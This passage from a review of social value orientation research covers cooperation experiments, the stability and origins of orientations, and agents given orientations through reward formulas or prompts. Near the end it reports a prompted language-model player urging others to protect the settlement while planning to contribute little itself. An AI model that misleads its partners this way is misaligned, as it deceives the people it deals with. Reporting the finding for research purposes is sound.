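Payoffs with little conflict of interest should also separate the groups, since competitors still have good reason to defect. Thielmann and colleagues found slight evidence of this in questionnaire scores for competitiveness, which predicted defection better in games with mild conflict. Orientation showed the opposite pattern.

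### Do prosocials cooperate on impulse?

Researchers can also use response times to test how the orientations differ. Individualists, for example, choose between divisions of money faster than competitors do, presumably because they need to look at only one of the two amounts. Under the spontaneous cooperation hypothesis, which is more contested, people's first impulse is to cooperate, and thinking longer makes them more selfish.

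Mischkowski and Glöckner (2016), in *Spontaneous cooperation for prosocials, but not for proselfs*, tested whether this depends on orientation. In three studies, 743 people played a public goods game once, in groups of four. The experimenters doubled the contributions and split them evenly. Participants read the rules on one screen and entered their contribution on the next. Only the second screen was timed, so decision times excluded time spent reading the rules. Afterwards everyone completed the Slider Measure.

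A tenfold increase in decision time, from about 3 seconds to about 32, was associated with a 19-percentage-point drop in contributions. The drop occurred only among prosocials, as proselfs gave little however long they took. This difference between the groups was clear in the combined data, but among the separate studies it reached conventional significance only in the largest, which had 504 people from representative American and German samples.

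Mischkowski and Glöckner suggest that prosocial people may cooperate by default, and that deliberation sometimes overrides this. A prosocial person who thinks about the game longer may start to doubt that the others will contribute. The researchers acknowledge that their data cannot establish this, because they measured decision times without manipulating them. People who were already inclined to give less may simply have needed more time.

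*Cooperation, Response Time, and Social Value Orientation*, a later meta-analysis of eight studies with 5,232 participants, supports a different explanation. Slower decisions again went with less cooperation among prosocials, but with more among individualists. Strong prosocials cooperated quickly and strong individualists defected quickly, while people with weaker preferences took longer and chose less extreme amounts. On this account, a slow decision reflects conflict between two attractive options, whether or not the quick answer is the generous one.

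The two-weight model fits the second account well. In Mischkowski and Glöckner's game, each token a person gives reduces their own payoff by 0.5 and raises the other three players' combined payoff by 1.5. If w applies to the sum of the others' gains, giving a token changes the person's utility by 1.5w − 0.5. Someone with w = 0 loses 0.5 in utility, someone with w = 2/3 gains 0.5, and someone with w = 1/3 neither gains nor loses, so only the third faces a hard decision. If people take longer to decide when the difference in utility is small, decisions should be slowest near the threshold of w = 1/3 and fast on both sides of it.

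The meta-analysis also suggests that Mischkowski and Glöckner found no effect of time among proselfs because their proself group ranged from firm individualists to people with a fair amount of concern for others. Impulse may not matter much in general. Thielmann and colleagues found that impulsivity and self-control were almost unrelated to prosocial behaviour, and they note that other researchers have had trouble replicating the spontaneous cooperation effect.

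### Does real money weaken the link?

The gap between unpaid studies (0.39) and paid ones (0.23) is the largest in the 2009 meta-analysis. It affects how seriously to take the other results, because orientation would be of little use if it predicted generosity only when no real money was at stake.

One explanation is that people can look generous in unpaid tasks without giving up any money. Another is that a study that pays for the game but measures orientation with imaginary points uses hypothetical choices to predict choices about real money. If this mismatch is the cause, paying for both tasks should restore the link between orientation and cooperation.

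Some evidence supports the mismatch explanation. Mischkowski and Glöckner told participants that a random draw would decide whether they were paid for the game or for the Slider, so their choices in either could cost them money. The correlation between the two was 0.48, partly because of differences between the three samples, since those that scored higher on the Slider also contributed more on average. Ackermann and Murphy, who also paid for both tasks, found a correlation of 0.32 in a single round, which is still above the average for paid studies.

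There is also an argument that payment should strengthen the link. When choices are hypothetical, selfish people can act generously without losing money, and they have the most to gain from looking generous. Real money would then separate them from people who are willing to give some up to benefit others.

Thielmann and colleagues tested the effect of payment with more data, comparing 53 samples that made hypothetical choices with 169 that played for money. They also controlled for the type of game, the size of the group and whether people played repeatedly. Payment did not significantly change the correlation between orientation and prosocial behaviour. However, Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy predicted selfishness significantly better in hypothetical games than in paid ones. People who hide such traits on a questionnaire may also hide them in a game when no money is at stake.

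The two meta-analyses are not perfectly comparable, since the later one includes games that are not social dilemmas. But most of its samples on orientation came from social dilemmas, and it accounts for differences between paid and unpaid studies that could have produced the gap in the earlier one. It is therefore doubtful that payment itself weakens the link between orientation and cooperation.

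### Is the prediction circular?

A sceptic could object that none of these correlations is surprising, because orientation tasks ask people to divide money with a stranger and a social dilemma, in effect, asks them to do it again. On this view, the first choice may predict the second, but it does not explain why people make either.

Thielmann and colleagues accept part of this. They think orientation predicts cooperation better than other traits partly because researchers measure it with game-like choices but measure most other traits with questionnaires.

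But the shared format does not seem to explain most of the link. If it did, orientation should predict choices in the dictator game, which is practically another item of the same task, far better than it predicts cooperation in social dilemmas. The correlations were similar, at 0.32 for the dictator game and 0.28 for social dilemmas. Orientation also did not predict responders' choices in the ultimatum game, even though responders too choose between two divisions of money, one of which gives both players nothing.

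Questionnaires that don't ask people to divide money give similar results. Honesty-humility correlated with behaviour at 0.26 in the dictator game, 0.18 in social dilemmas and 0.02 for responders. These correlations fall in the same order as those for orientation. In Haesevoets and colleagues' first experiment, people filled in questionnaires on their motives within a week of playing. Prosocial motives correlated with cooperation at 0.20 in the giving game and 0.16 in the taking game, and selfish motives at −0.17 and −0.27. In social dilemmas, the correlation was 0.28 for orientation and 0.18 for honesty-humility. The difference roughly indicates how much orientation's correlation might be raised by the format its measures share with the games. It could also mean that dividing money measures the relevant motive better than agreeing with statements about oneself does.

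Another problem with the objection is that strategy and fear play no part in the orientation task, because the recipient makes no choice. If the task then predicts cooperation in a dilemma, some of that cooperation must reflect what people want for each other. A correlation between choices in two dilemmas could not show this, because the same hopes and fears might explain both choices.

The correlations are too low to support the charge, as it stands, that the task merely repeats the game. If it did, the two should correlate about as strongly as a game correlates with itself, at 0.70 or more. The modest correlations suggest that the model isn't trivial, but also that its predictions are not very accurate.

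A fuller answer to the charge is that the model predicts things nobody would guess from the orientation task alone. It has predicted how ultimatum responders behave, how competitors choose baseball caps and, with an added assumption about conflict, how long decisions take. These predictions concern groups or the direction of an effect. The model has done worse with exact predictions for individuals, such as the one Greiff and colleagues tested with their prisoner's dilemma.

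### Outside the laboratory

Behaviour that involves no points or payoff tables better tests whether orientation is more than a habit of dividing money. In *Who volunteers in psychology experiments?*, Van Lange, Schippers and Balliet (2010) gave the Triple-Dominance Measure to 67 psychology students at the end of a lecture in Amsterdam. They then asked the students to leave their contact details if they were willing to take part in future research, without mentioning payment. Of the prosocials, 93% left their details, compared with 67% of the individualists and competitors. The difference is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.33, as strong as the link in laboratory games, though it is based on only 62 people whose orientation could be classified.

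A second study offered 308 psychology and economics students €7 an hour. This time 41% of prosocials and 37% of individualists signed up, but only 12.5% of competitors. The overall association was weaker, at 0.18 on a scale comparable to a correlation (Cramér's V), and between prosocials and individualists it almost disappeared, at 0.04. This fits the two-weight model, since an individualist has no reason to give up an hour for the good of science but may well do so for €7. Van Lange and colleagues suggest that small payments fail to attract competitors because they bring no advantage over anyone else. Only about four competitors signed up, so the exact percentage for them is unreliable.

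People who leave contact details may also not turn up. In 1989 Charles McClintock and Scott Allison wrote to students whose orientation they had measured and asked them to volunteer between 0 and 10 hours as research participants. Orientation did not predict who replied, but prosocials offered significantly more hours.

Orientation was also related to what students studied. Prosocials made up 57% of the psychology students and 36% of the economics students, while competitors made up 6% and 17% (an association of 0.24). Prosocial people may prefer psychology, or a few weeks of economics lectures may have changed how students answered. Either way, psychologists and economists tend to recruit their own students, so part of the difference in how much cooperation they find may come from their participants' orientations.

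Van Lange and colleagues describe a 2007 study in which prosocials were more likely than others to give to organisations that help the poor or the ill, but orientation had no significant link with donations to sports and recreation. They argue that orientation matters most when donors get nothing back, whereas someone who gives to a sports club may well use it. This fits the idea that a trait shows only where the situation calls for a sacrifice. They do not give the size of either link.

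People who know someone well can apparently notice that person's orientation too. Van Lange and colleagues cite a 1979 study by Daryl Bem and Charles Lord in which friends and roommates described prosocials, individualists and competitors differently. Their descriptions, which did not come from an allocation task, tended to present prosocials as more moralistic, fastidious and concerned with philosophical problems.

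Evidence is scarcest for communities that share a pasture, a forest or a fishery, where cooperation arguably matters most. In *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons*, Pedrazzini, Gurtner and colleagues (2025) reviewed 135 papers, including 102 experiments and only 16 correlational studies. They identified values and personality traits as one of nine influences on cooperation, alongside gender, social status, identification with the group, trust, incentives, communication, social norms and anonymity. They point out that researchers have rarely run social dilemma experiments in real commons, so the laboratory results remain largely untested there.

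Orientation may predict cooperation less well in successful commons, because they have rules that change the payoffs. Pedrazzini and colleagues retell Elinor Ostrom's account of Törbel, a Swiss village where an association has regulated the communal land since 1483. Villagers may send only as many cows to the meadow as they can feed through the winter, and elected officials fine anyone who sends more. In Dawes's overgrazed common, only a herdsman with a substantial w holds back from adding a second bull. If adding it reliably brought a fine worth more than the extra beef, a herdsman with w = 0 would hold back too, and differences in orientation would have little effect on how many animals people graze.

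## Where orientations come from and how stable they are

Psychologists usually define social value orientation as a stable preference. Predicting cooperation from a Slider score assumes this stability, since the score must still apply next month, with another partner and in another task. But people's choices may instead depend on their partner and the situation, in which case the score reflects the conditions of the test as much as the person.

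### The same questions every month

The 495 people whom de Matos Fernandes and colleagues tested with the Slider Measure each month from January to June 2021 were a random subset of a representative Dutch panel, and the amounts they divided were hypothetical. Their June scores correlated with their earlier scores as follows:

| Earlier month | Months before June | Correlation with June |
|---|---|---|
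| May | 1 | 0.84 |
| April | 2 | 0.83 |
| March | 3 | 0.81 |
| February | 4 | 0.70 |
| January | 5 | 0.66 |

If orientations drifted steadily, the correlation should fall steadily as the gap between rounds grows, but it barely falls over the first three months. The January and February rounds correlated at 0.75, less than the March and June rounds, which were three months apart. The lower figures therefore probably come more from noisy answers in the early rounds than from changes in what people wanted. Later answers may have been more consistent because people had got used to the questions or remembered their previous answers.

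Among the 230 people who took part in all six rounds, 78% of the variance in scores came from differences between people rather than changes within the same person over time. This figure excludes inconsistent sets of answers, about 14% of the total. A much stricter filter raised the figure to 90%, but only 103 people passed it.

Scores moved by about 4 degrees on average from one month to the next. The share of people who changed category was 17% between January and February and 9% between May and June. People near the boundary of 22.45 degrees changed most often, so many of these changes were small movements across it. Categories are less stable over longer periods. De Matos Fernandes and colleagues cite a 1999 study in which 59% of people kept the same category over 19 months.

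They conclude that their results support calling social value orientation a personality trait. People's scores did largely keep the same rank order over half a year. But the recipient was always a stranger, so someone who is generous to strangers and spiteful to rivals would also get the same score every month.

### Attachment, siblings and age

Van Lange and colleagues proposed in 1997 that people learn their orientation from dealing with others, first as children and then throughout adult life. They did not rule out genetic influences, but the genetic research they cited was about altruism and aggression in general, not how people divide money. They tested their proposal in four Dutch studies.

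Two of the studies concerned attachment, or how secure people feel in close relationships, which attachment theory traces to early care. A child who can rely on a parent may learn to trust others and so become more cooperative. In the larger study, of 573 people, prosocials scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on secure attachment than individualists and competitors. In the other, of 136 people in relationships, prosocials felt more secure with their partners.

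The evidence that prosocials are more securely attached was weak from the start. In the larger study, answers to the five questions on security were so inconsistent that Van Lange and colleagues dropped two of the questions, and the remaining three still had an internal consistency of only 0.57. Prosocials also scored slightly higher on anxious attachment, which is a form of insecurity.

The third study compared the families of 631 people. Sharing toys and attention with siblings might teach children to cooperate, or it might teach them that others don't. Prosocials had 2.03 siblings on average, individualists 1.63 and competitors 1.71. Sisters accounted for about four fifths of the difference. Prosocials had 1.05 sisters on average, and the other two groups had about 0.75.

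The fourth study used a sample of 1,728 people meant to represent the Dutch adult population. Among the 1,593 whom the researchers could classify, older people were much more often prosocial:

| Age | Prosocial | Individualist | Competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–29 | 56% | 31% | 13% |
| 30–44 | 67% | 25% | 8% |
| 45–59 | 78% | 16% | 6% |
| 60 and over | 82% | 15% | 3% |

Van Lange and colleagues suggest that people gradually learn that cooperation benefits them, or that having children and junior colleagues requires them to help more. They also suggest that older people grew up in closer communities, which would produce the same age differences even if nobody's orientation changed. A single survey cannot separate the effects of ageing from differences between generations. If ageing is responsible, the change is slow. A rise of 26 percentage points over roughly 45 years is about half a point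 a year, far too little to detect in six monthly tests.

The age pattern also means that student samples understate how common prosocials are. The youngest group closely resembled earlier samples made up mainly of students. About 61% of people in those earlier samples were prosocial, compared with 71% of the representative sample. The proportions in the earlier samples were almost identical in the United States and the Netherlands, which is direct cross-national evidence on orientation itself, though from only two wealthy Western countries.

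Other cross-cultural research mostly measured cooperation and competition among children. It generally found more cooperation in close-knit rural communities, where families also tend to be larger. In 1982, George Knight and Spencer Kagan found that Mexican American children cooperated more than Anglo-American children and came from larger families, but the number of siblings did not predict cooperation.

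IJzerman and Denissen (2019), in *Social value orientation and attachment*, tried to replicate the attachment result with 879 first-year students in Tilburg. They measured orientation with the same nine questions but used newer attachment questionnaires. Prosocials and proselfs differed by 0.03 standard deviations in attachment anxiety and 0.07 in avoidance, and neither difference was significant. Any real difference on these two scales is probably smaller than about 0.2 standard deviations.

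The result for security is less conclusive. Only two of the four yearly surveys included a security scale, which left 414 people for the comparison. Prosocials scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.06 to 0.36, so the data are compatible with both no difference and the difference found in the original study. The scale's internal consistency was even lower than in the original study, at 0.47 in one year and 0.36 in the other. IJzerman and Denissen regard security as a combination of low anxiety and low avoidance, so they give more weight to the anxiety and avoidance scales.

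The sibling result also failed to replicate in *Many Labs 2* (2018), in which Klein and colleagues repeated published studies across many samples and settings. They found an effect close to zero, although they measured orientation differently. In *The development of social value orientation*, a later preregistered study with two large online samples, Liu, Wang and Van Lange again found that prosocial people were more securely attached and less avoidant, and had more siblings, especially sisters. Two replications have failed and Van Lange helped to run the one that succeeded, so the links with attachment and siblings are at best small. Neither IJzerman and Denissen nor Klein and colleagues retested the age pattern, which Van Lange considers the most important of the four findings.

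### Four partners, one set of questions

Retests keep the recipient the same, so they cannot show whether the weight a person gives to others' outcomes depends on who the others are. Sawyer (1966) found that people weighed another person's outcomes against their own very differently depending on whether the other was a friend, a stranger or an antagonist. Ackermann, Fleiß and Murphy (2013), in *Reciprocity as an individual difference*, tested whether learning how a stranger treats others is enough to change this weight.

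They first had 148 people choose one of four divisions between themselves and an unknown person, each matching one of the four orientations. The participants did not know that anyone would see their choice, so they had no reason to pretend to be kind.

Another 148 people first completed the Slider Measure for an unknown person. They then completed it four more times, in random order, once for each type of partner from the first group, after seeing that partner's choices. Every 100 points was worth €2.50 in real money. The partners made no further choices, so participants could not gain by rewarding or punishing them.

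| Partner's earlier choice (kept, gave) | Average score | Score fell | No change | Score rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 21.1 | | | |
| Competitor (85, 15) | 12.4 | 59.8% | 16.5% | 23.6% |
| Individualist (100, 50) | 17.7 | 47.5% | 22.6% | 29.9% |
| Prosocial (85, 85) | 28.7 | 15.3% | 15.3% | 69.4% |
| Altruist (50, 100) | 28.5 | 15.8% | 18.7% | 65.5% |

Between 77% and 85% of people changed their score, depending on the partner, and only about one in ten kept the same score for every partner. Some of these changes must be noise, since a single different answer is enough to move a score. But mistakes should raise scores about as often as they lower them, so we can allow for them by subtracting the changes in the unexpected direction from those in the expected one. By this estimate, at least 36% of people responded to the competitor, 18% to the individualist, 54% to the prosocial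 and 50% to the altruist.

Another explanation is that people wanted equal totals all along. The partner's earlier choice also paid out, so someone facing the competitor had already received 15 while the competitor kept 85. Choosing (85, 15) in return would leave each with 100. Ackermann and colleagues checked the answers of 38 people who had leaned towards equality with an unknown person, and only one responded to the competitor as a competitor would. The most common score was −7.82, which people get by taking the most for themselves and leaving the partner as little as possible on the one question where doing so doesn't reduce their own payoff.

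This rules out a wish for equality regardless of the sacrifice, but not a milder dislike of inequality. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a person with α = 0.7 and β = 0.6 seeks equality with a stranger but scores exactly −7.82 with the competitor, because catching up would mean giving up too much of their own payoff.

The altruistic partner, who had kept 50 and given away 100, provides a better test. The average score for this partner was practically the same as for the prosocial partner, who had left both people with 85. People who disliked inequality should have returned much more to the altruist, so participants seem to have responded to kindness itself, and not just to the inequality it created.

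The two-weight formula has no place for such a response. The questions and amounts were the same all five times, so someone with a fixed w should have given the same answers all five times. To fit what people did, the formula needs a separate weight for each recipient:

U = x + wⱼ·y,

where j is the person who receives y. Ackermann and colleagues estimate the average weight at 0.42 for an unknown person, 0.25 for the competitor, 0.35 for the individualist and 0.58 for the prosocial. They use the tangent of the Slider score, which measures w only roughly, but even rough differences of this size can change a prediction.

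For example, in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, a player needs a w above 0.5 to cooperate, whatever they expect the other to do. Someone with a fixed w of 0.42 would always defect. With the partner-specific weights, the same person cooperates with a known prosocial and defects against a known competitor. Conditional cooperation can therefore arise even in a game where expectations about the other's move do not affect the choice. The changes in Slider scores after ten rounds of a public goods game also suggest that people's weights depend on whom they are interacting with.

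People also differed in how they responded. Some individualists gave every partner the same answers, while others became generous towards the prosocial and the altruist. People who scored high with an unknown person mostly scored lower with unkind partners, and people who scored low mostly scored higher with kind ones (correlations of 0.48 and −0.47). Part of this pattern would appear in any repeated measurement, because a score that is high by chance tends to be lower the next time. None of the six personality traits that Ackermann and colleagues measured predicted how much people changed overall.

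### When both people choose

A person's score may change with the form of the task, even when the partner stays unknown. Greiff and colleagues compared four forms of the Slider task. In two of them, only one person's choice counted, and people knew their role beforehand in one form and learned it afterwards from a random draw in the other. In the remaining two, both people's choices counted, and the screen showed the separate divisions in one form and a table of the joint payoffs in the other.

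Since each player's payoff in both games was simply the sum of what the two choices gave them, someone with a fixed w should have chosen the same way in all four forms. Only 16 of the 192 people got the same score every time, and for only 37 did the scores stay within 5 degrees. The scores correlated as follows:

| | Roles drawn afterwards | Game shown as divisions | Game shown as a table |
|---|---|---|---|
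| **Roles known beforehand** | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| **Roles drawn afterwards** | | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| **Game shown as divisions** | | | 0.41 |

The correlation of 0.26 between the one-sided choice and the table game is less striking given that the two one-sided tasks correlated at only 0.52. The full Slider Measure's retest correlations of 0.79 or more are too high a standard for this experiment, which offered five options per question instead of nine. Still, the table game changed people's choices further. Scores differed by an average of 13.5 degrees between the table game and the choice with known roles, compared with 8.9 degrees between the two one-sided tasks.

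How the game is displayed seems to affect scores more than whether the other player can act. When the game appeared as separate divisions, scores matched those from the one-sided task with roles drawn afterwards about as closely as scores from the two one-sided tasks matched each other. They matched scores from the table version of the same game less closely. Greiff and colleagues infer that showing separate divisions hides the strategic side of the game, so people treat it as a simple choice about how to divide money.

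They also found that prosocials became less generous in the table game and proselfs became more generous. This shift needs no psychological explanation, such as their suggestion that people try to match an average player, whom prosocials imagine as more selfish than themselves and proselfs as less selfish. When two scores correlate only weakly, people who are extreme on one tend to be closer to the average on the other. Given the correlation of 0.41, prosocials, who averaged 32.8 when they saw divisions, should average about 26.5 with the table, and proselfs should rise from 8.0 to about 14.2. The actual averages were close to this, at 27.4 and 13.7.

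Smaller details of the procedure also changed the average scores. The 96 people whose choices counted in both one-sided tasks averaged 16.5 when they knew they would decide and 19.5 when a later draw would determine whether they did. Generosity costs less on average when the choice may never take effect. The other 96 made only hypothetical choices when roles were known. They averaged 19.5 in that task and 16.5 in the one where their choices could cost them money.

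### What a single angle stands for

A person's score changes by about 4 degrees over a month and by 9 to 14 degrees when the task changes, and the average score shifts by 16 degrees depending on whether the partner is competitive or prosocial. These figures come from different samples, and only the Dutch panel's choices were hypothetical throughout, but they suggest that a score is fairly stable only while the recipient and the task stay the same.

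Most orientation tasks don't specify the recipient, so people have to imagine one. They might average how they would treat each kind of person they could meet. Data from Ackermann and colleagues allow a rough check. Of the 148 people in the first group, 73.6% chose the prosocial division, 16.9% the individualist, 5.4% the altruistic and 4.1% the competitive one. Weighting people's scores with each type of partner by these shares gives an average of about 26 degrees, but they scored only 21 with an unknown partner.

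They may have expected strangers to be less kind than these partners were, which would fit people's common tendency to overestimate selfishness. Or they may have been more generous simply because they knew something about the recipient. Either way, the angle is best read as how a person treats unspecified strangers on average in a one-sided choice, partly shaped by what they assume strangers are like. To predict how someone will treat a particular partner, researchers would need to measure how much weight that person gives to that partner's gains.

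## Orientations built into artificial agents

Researchers can set how much weight an artificial agent gives to its own and others' gains, then see how it behaves in a social dilemma. With people, they have to infer these weights from choices. Some computer scientists write an orientation into the quantity that a learning program maximises, while others describe one in words to a language model.

A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error. At each step it observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. It gradually adjusts its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to collect more reward over time. Several such agents in one environment may face a sequential social dilemma. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, define this as a game over many steps in which all agents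 get less when each follows the policy that is best for itself than they would by cooperating, but a single defector could exploit the cooperators.

In the game Cleanup, agents get a reward of 1 for each apple they pick in an orchard. Apples grow only while a nearby river is fairly clean, and cleaning the river earns no reward. In HarvestPatch, apples grow in patches, and a patch never regrows once an agent picks its last apple. Agents that learn only from their own rewards do badly in both games.

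### Agents with a target angle

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, brought social value orientation into this research. Their starting point is the reward angle, which describes how reward is currently divided:

reward angle = arctan(mean reward of the others / own reward).

An agent's orientation is a target for this angle, and the agent loses utility as the observed angle departs from the target:

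U = own reward − k × |target angle − reward angle|.

McKee and colleagues set k, the size of the penalty, to 0.2 in HarvestPatch and 0.1 in Cleanup, the values at which populations of altruists had earned the most in trial runs. (They write k as w, but it is not a weight ratio.)

The researchers trained populations of 30 agents and drew five for each game of 1,000 steps. For each environment, they trained 12 uniform populations, in which every agent had the same target, and 80 mixed ones, in which the targets varied around a mean. Equality in the table runs from 0, when one agent gets everything, to 1, when all get the same.

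| Population | Mean target | HarvestPatch: total reward | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: total reward | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform | 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform | 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed | 15° | 553 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Mixed | 30° | 659 | 0.94 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Mixed | 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
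| Mixed | 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed | 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The uniform altruists earned a lot in total, but most of it went to a few agents. They could not all reach a target of 90 degrees, because some agents had to receive the apples. Most worked for the group, and a few specialised in eating. McKee and colleagues therefore also compared the median agent's return. It was higher in mixed populations than in uniform ones, at 27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup.

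They credit diversity for this advantage, but the comparison is uneven. Two thirds of the uniform populations had targets at the extremes of 0 and 90 degrees, and none had a target of 75 degrees, where the mixed populations did best. Mixing made little difference at 45 degrees, the only mean target that both kinds of population shared. The best evidence for diversity comes from HarvestPatch, where mixed populations with high targets had somewhat higher median returns if their targets were more varied (p = 0.030). Cleanup showed no clear effect of this kind (p = 0.30).

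In one mixed population from each environment, the targets did shape what individual agents learned. Agents with higher targets cleaned more of the river and went to it while apples were still in view. In HarvestPatch, they more often left the last apple of a patch uneaten and kept further away from other agents, which protected the patches.

### A target is not a weight

An agent with a target of 45 degrees prefers equal rewards, which is different from giving equal weight to its own and others' rewards. Suppose an agent can choose between an outcome that gives it 4 and the others 4 on average, and one that gives it 10 and the others 6 on average. With equal weights (w = 1), the second outcome is better, at 16 against 8. With a target of 45 degrees and a penalty of 30 per radian, the first outcome is exactly on target and is worth 4. The second has a reward angle of 31 degrees, which is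 0.245 radians off target, so it is worth 10 − 7.35, or about 2.7, and the agent chooses the first outcome even though everyone gets less.

A penalty of 30 is far larger than the 0.2 in HarvestPatch, but rewards in that game are tiny when averaged over time. The median agent in the mixed populations earned about 0.03 per step. Dividing the rewards in the example by 200 gives 0.02 each, or 0.05 and 0.03. With a penalty of 0.2, the first outcome is worth 0.02 to the agent and the second only 0.001, so it again chooses the outcome that is worse for everyone. With the original rewards of 4 each, or 10 and 6, the same agent would choose the second. The reward angle doesn't depend on the size of the rewards, but the effect of the penalty does, so changing the value of an apple can reverse the agent's preferences. In the two-weight model, multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves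 the agent's preferences unchanged.

A target of 45 degrees therefore resembles inequality aversion more than concern for the joint gain. An individualist in the two-weight model doesn't care what others get, but an agent with a target of 0 degrees meets it only if the others get nothing. With a penalty of 0.2, it would rather earn 0.001 while the others earn nothing than have everyone earn 0.02. In practice, the populations with this target learned much as purely selfish agents had in earlier studies.

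Two years later, a different formula replaced the target with weights. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, let each agent maximise

U = own reward × cos θ + mean reward of the others × sin θ,

where θ is the preference angle. This is Griesinger and Livingston's model with the weight applied to the mean of the others' outcomes rather than their sum. An agent at 0 degrees now ignores the others, and no agent between 0 and 90 degrees turns down an outcome that is better for everyone.

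They tested the formula in Coins, a game for two players who each have a colour. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but picking up one of the other player's colour also deducts 2 points from that player. Counting only these immediate payoffs, an agent should leave the other's coins alone if w is above 0.5, or 27 degrees. As the model predicts, agents at 45 degrees learned to leave them and agents at 0 degrees never did. In three studies, 501 people then played with the trained agents and rated those at 45 degrees much warmer than those at 0 degrees. People who saw an agent as warmer were also more likely to choose another round with it over playing alone. Some people took advantage of the 45-degree agents and said afterwards that they felt bad about it.

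### Adding fairness to the weights

Weighted agents can still split into workers and eaters, because a plain sum is the same whoever gets the apples. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, used a curved formula instead:

U = (αx^ρ + (1 − α)y^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here α is the weight on the agent's own outcome x, and ρ sets the concern for equality. At ρ = 1, the formula is the ordinary weighted sum. As ρ falls, utility depends increasingly on the smaller outcome. The outcomes x and y are future rewards added up over time. Unless ρ = 1, it matters whether rewards are added up before or after the formula is applied. If the formula were applied at each moment, an agent that cleans now and eats later would look badly off at one moment and privileged at the next.

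In Cleanup, Wei and colleagues chose α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2 after a search. When both agents have the same amount, this gives w = 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, well above equal concern. When the other agent has three times as much, w falls to about 1.

They trained pairs of agents ten times in a hard version of Cleanup, where half the attempts to clean failed. Both agents learned to clean in nine runs. The pairs earned 0.31 per step in total, compared with 0.18 for agents that maximised the average reward, 0.14 for inequality-averse agents and 0.12 for selfish ones. In every run with the agents that maximised the average, which are equivalent to the two-weight model at w = 1, one agent did all the cleaning. In Harvest, a game much like HarvestPatch, the new agents also earned the most (0.72, against 0.58, 0.43 and 0.49), but Wei and colleagues trained each method from only one random starting point.

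The new agents differ from the others in both weight and curvature, so Wei and colleagues also varied the two separately in Cleanup. More weight on the other's rewards led to more cleaning, although at the highest weights one agent again did most of it. Lowering the curvature parameter ρ, which increases concern for equality, didn't change the amount of cleaning, but the agents shared the cleaning and the apples more evenly. In Harvest, the weight affected the results and ρ had little effect.

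Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, used logarithms. An agent maximises the logarithm of its own payoff plus α times the sum of the logarithms of the others' payoffs. A given gain counts for more when it goes to someone who has little. Xu and colleagues show that mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma becomes an equilibrium when α reaches

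(log T − log R)/(log R − log S).

With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the logarithmic model's threshold for cooperating is 0.26 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. An agent with α = 0.5 would therefore cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector. In the two-weight model, the threshold in this game is a w of 0.5 whatever the other player does. The logarithmic thresholds also depend on the level of the payoffs, unlike those of the two-weight model. Adding 10 to every payoff raises the threshold against a cooperator from 0.26 to 0.44.

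Xu and colleagues then trained seven agents in Cleanup. With α = 1, the group ate about 120 apples per game, in fairly equal shares. Agents that maximised the plain total ate about 40, and only two of the seven learned to harvest. Among the agents that used logarithms, α = 0.7 gave the largest harvest and α = 1 the smallest. Xu and colleagues suggest that a fully altruistic agent struggles to learn which actions work because so many of the rewards it learns from are unrelated to its own actions.

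Fairness did not reduce the group's total reward in either of these studies, but it did when Mohamed and colleagues trained five agents in Cleanup. Their most productive group, whose agents valued the others' average outcome, ate 1,530 apples, but the two lowest-earning agents did 96% of the cleaning and one of them earned nothing. The best inequality-averse group ate about 12% fewer apples and shared both the apples and the cleaning almost equally. Xu and colleagues trained for 300,000 steps and Mohamed and colleagues for 5 million, so the agents trained to maximise the total in the shorter study may not have had time to learn.

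All these formulas require the other agents' rewards, which an agent outside a simulation could rarely observe. Mohamed and colleagues therefore had each agent learn to predict its own rewards and use those predictions to estimate others' rewards from what it saw happening to them. In Cleanup, agents with a social value orientation harvested about as much with these estimates as with the true rewards. The method assumes that others value what the agent values, much as people project their own preferences onto strangers. When two of the five agents valued apples twice as much as the rest did, agents using the estimates could not detect the difference. Agents that saw the true rewards did not leave those two any more apples either.

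### An angle in the prompt

A language model receives no reward while it plays a game, so researchers usually give it an orientation by describing one in the prompt. Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen did this in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025), with Gemini 1.5 Flash playing a game called Port of Mars. Five players live in a settlement whose health starts at 100 and falls by 25 every round. Each player has ten blocks of time per round to spend on the settlement's health or on resources that earn points. If health reaches zero, everyone loses. Otherwise, the player with the most points wins.

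The five players in each group had angles of −15, 0, 15, 30 and 60 degrees. At the extremes, play followed the angle clearly:

| | −15° | 60° |
|---|---|---|
| Average points | 10 | 4 |
| Blocks spent on health per round | 3 | 7 |
| Use of "dirty cards", which earn points but damage health | 60% | 20% |

In between, the use of dirty cards did not fall steadily as the angle rose. Players' statements were also a poor guide to their orientation. When the player at −15 degrees led the group, it told the others to put the settlement's health first and then planned to contribute as little as possible itself.

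The prompt makes these results hard to attribute to the angle. It defined the angle as how a player values their own and others' outcomes, but then listed the category boundaries for Slider scores, which are on a different scale. By those boundaries, 60 degrees means altruism and −15 degrees means competitiveness. But a person who fits the two-weight model and has a preference angle of 60 degrees would count as prosocial on the Slider, and one at −15 degrees would count as an individualist. The model may have been following the category labels. The prompt also told every player to earn more points than the others, which is a competitor's goal.

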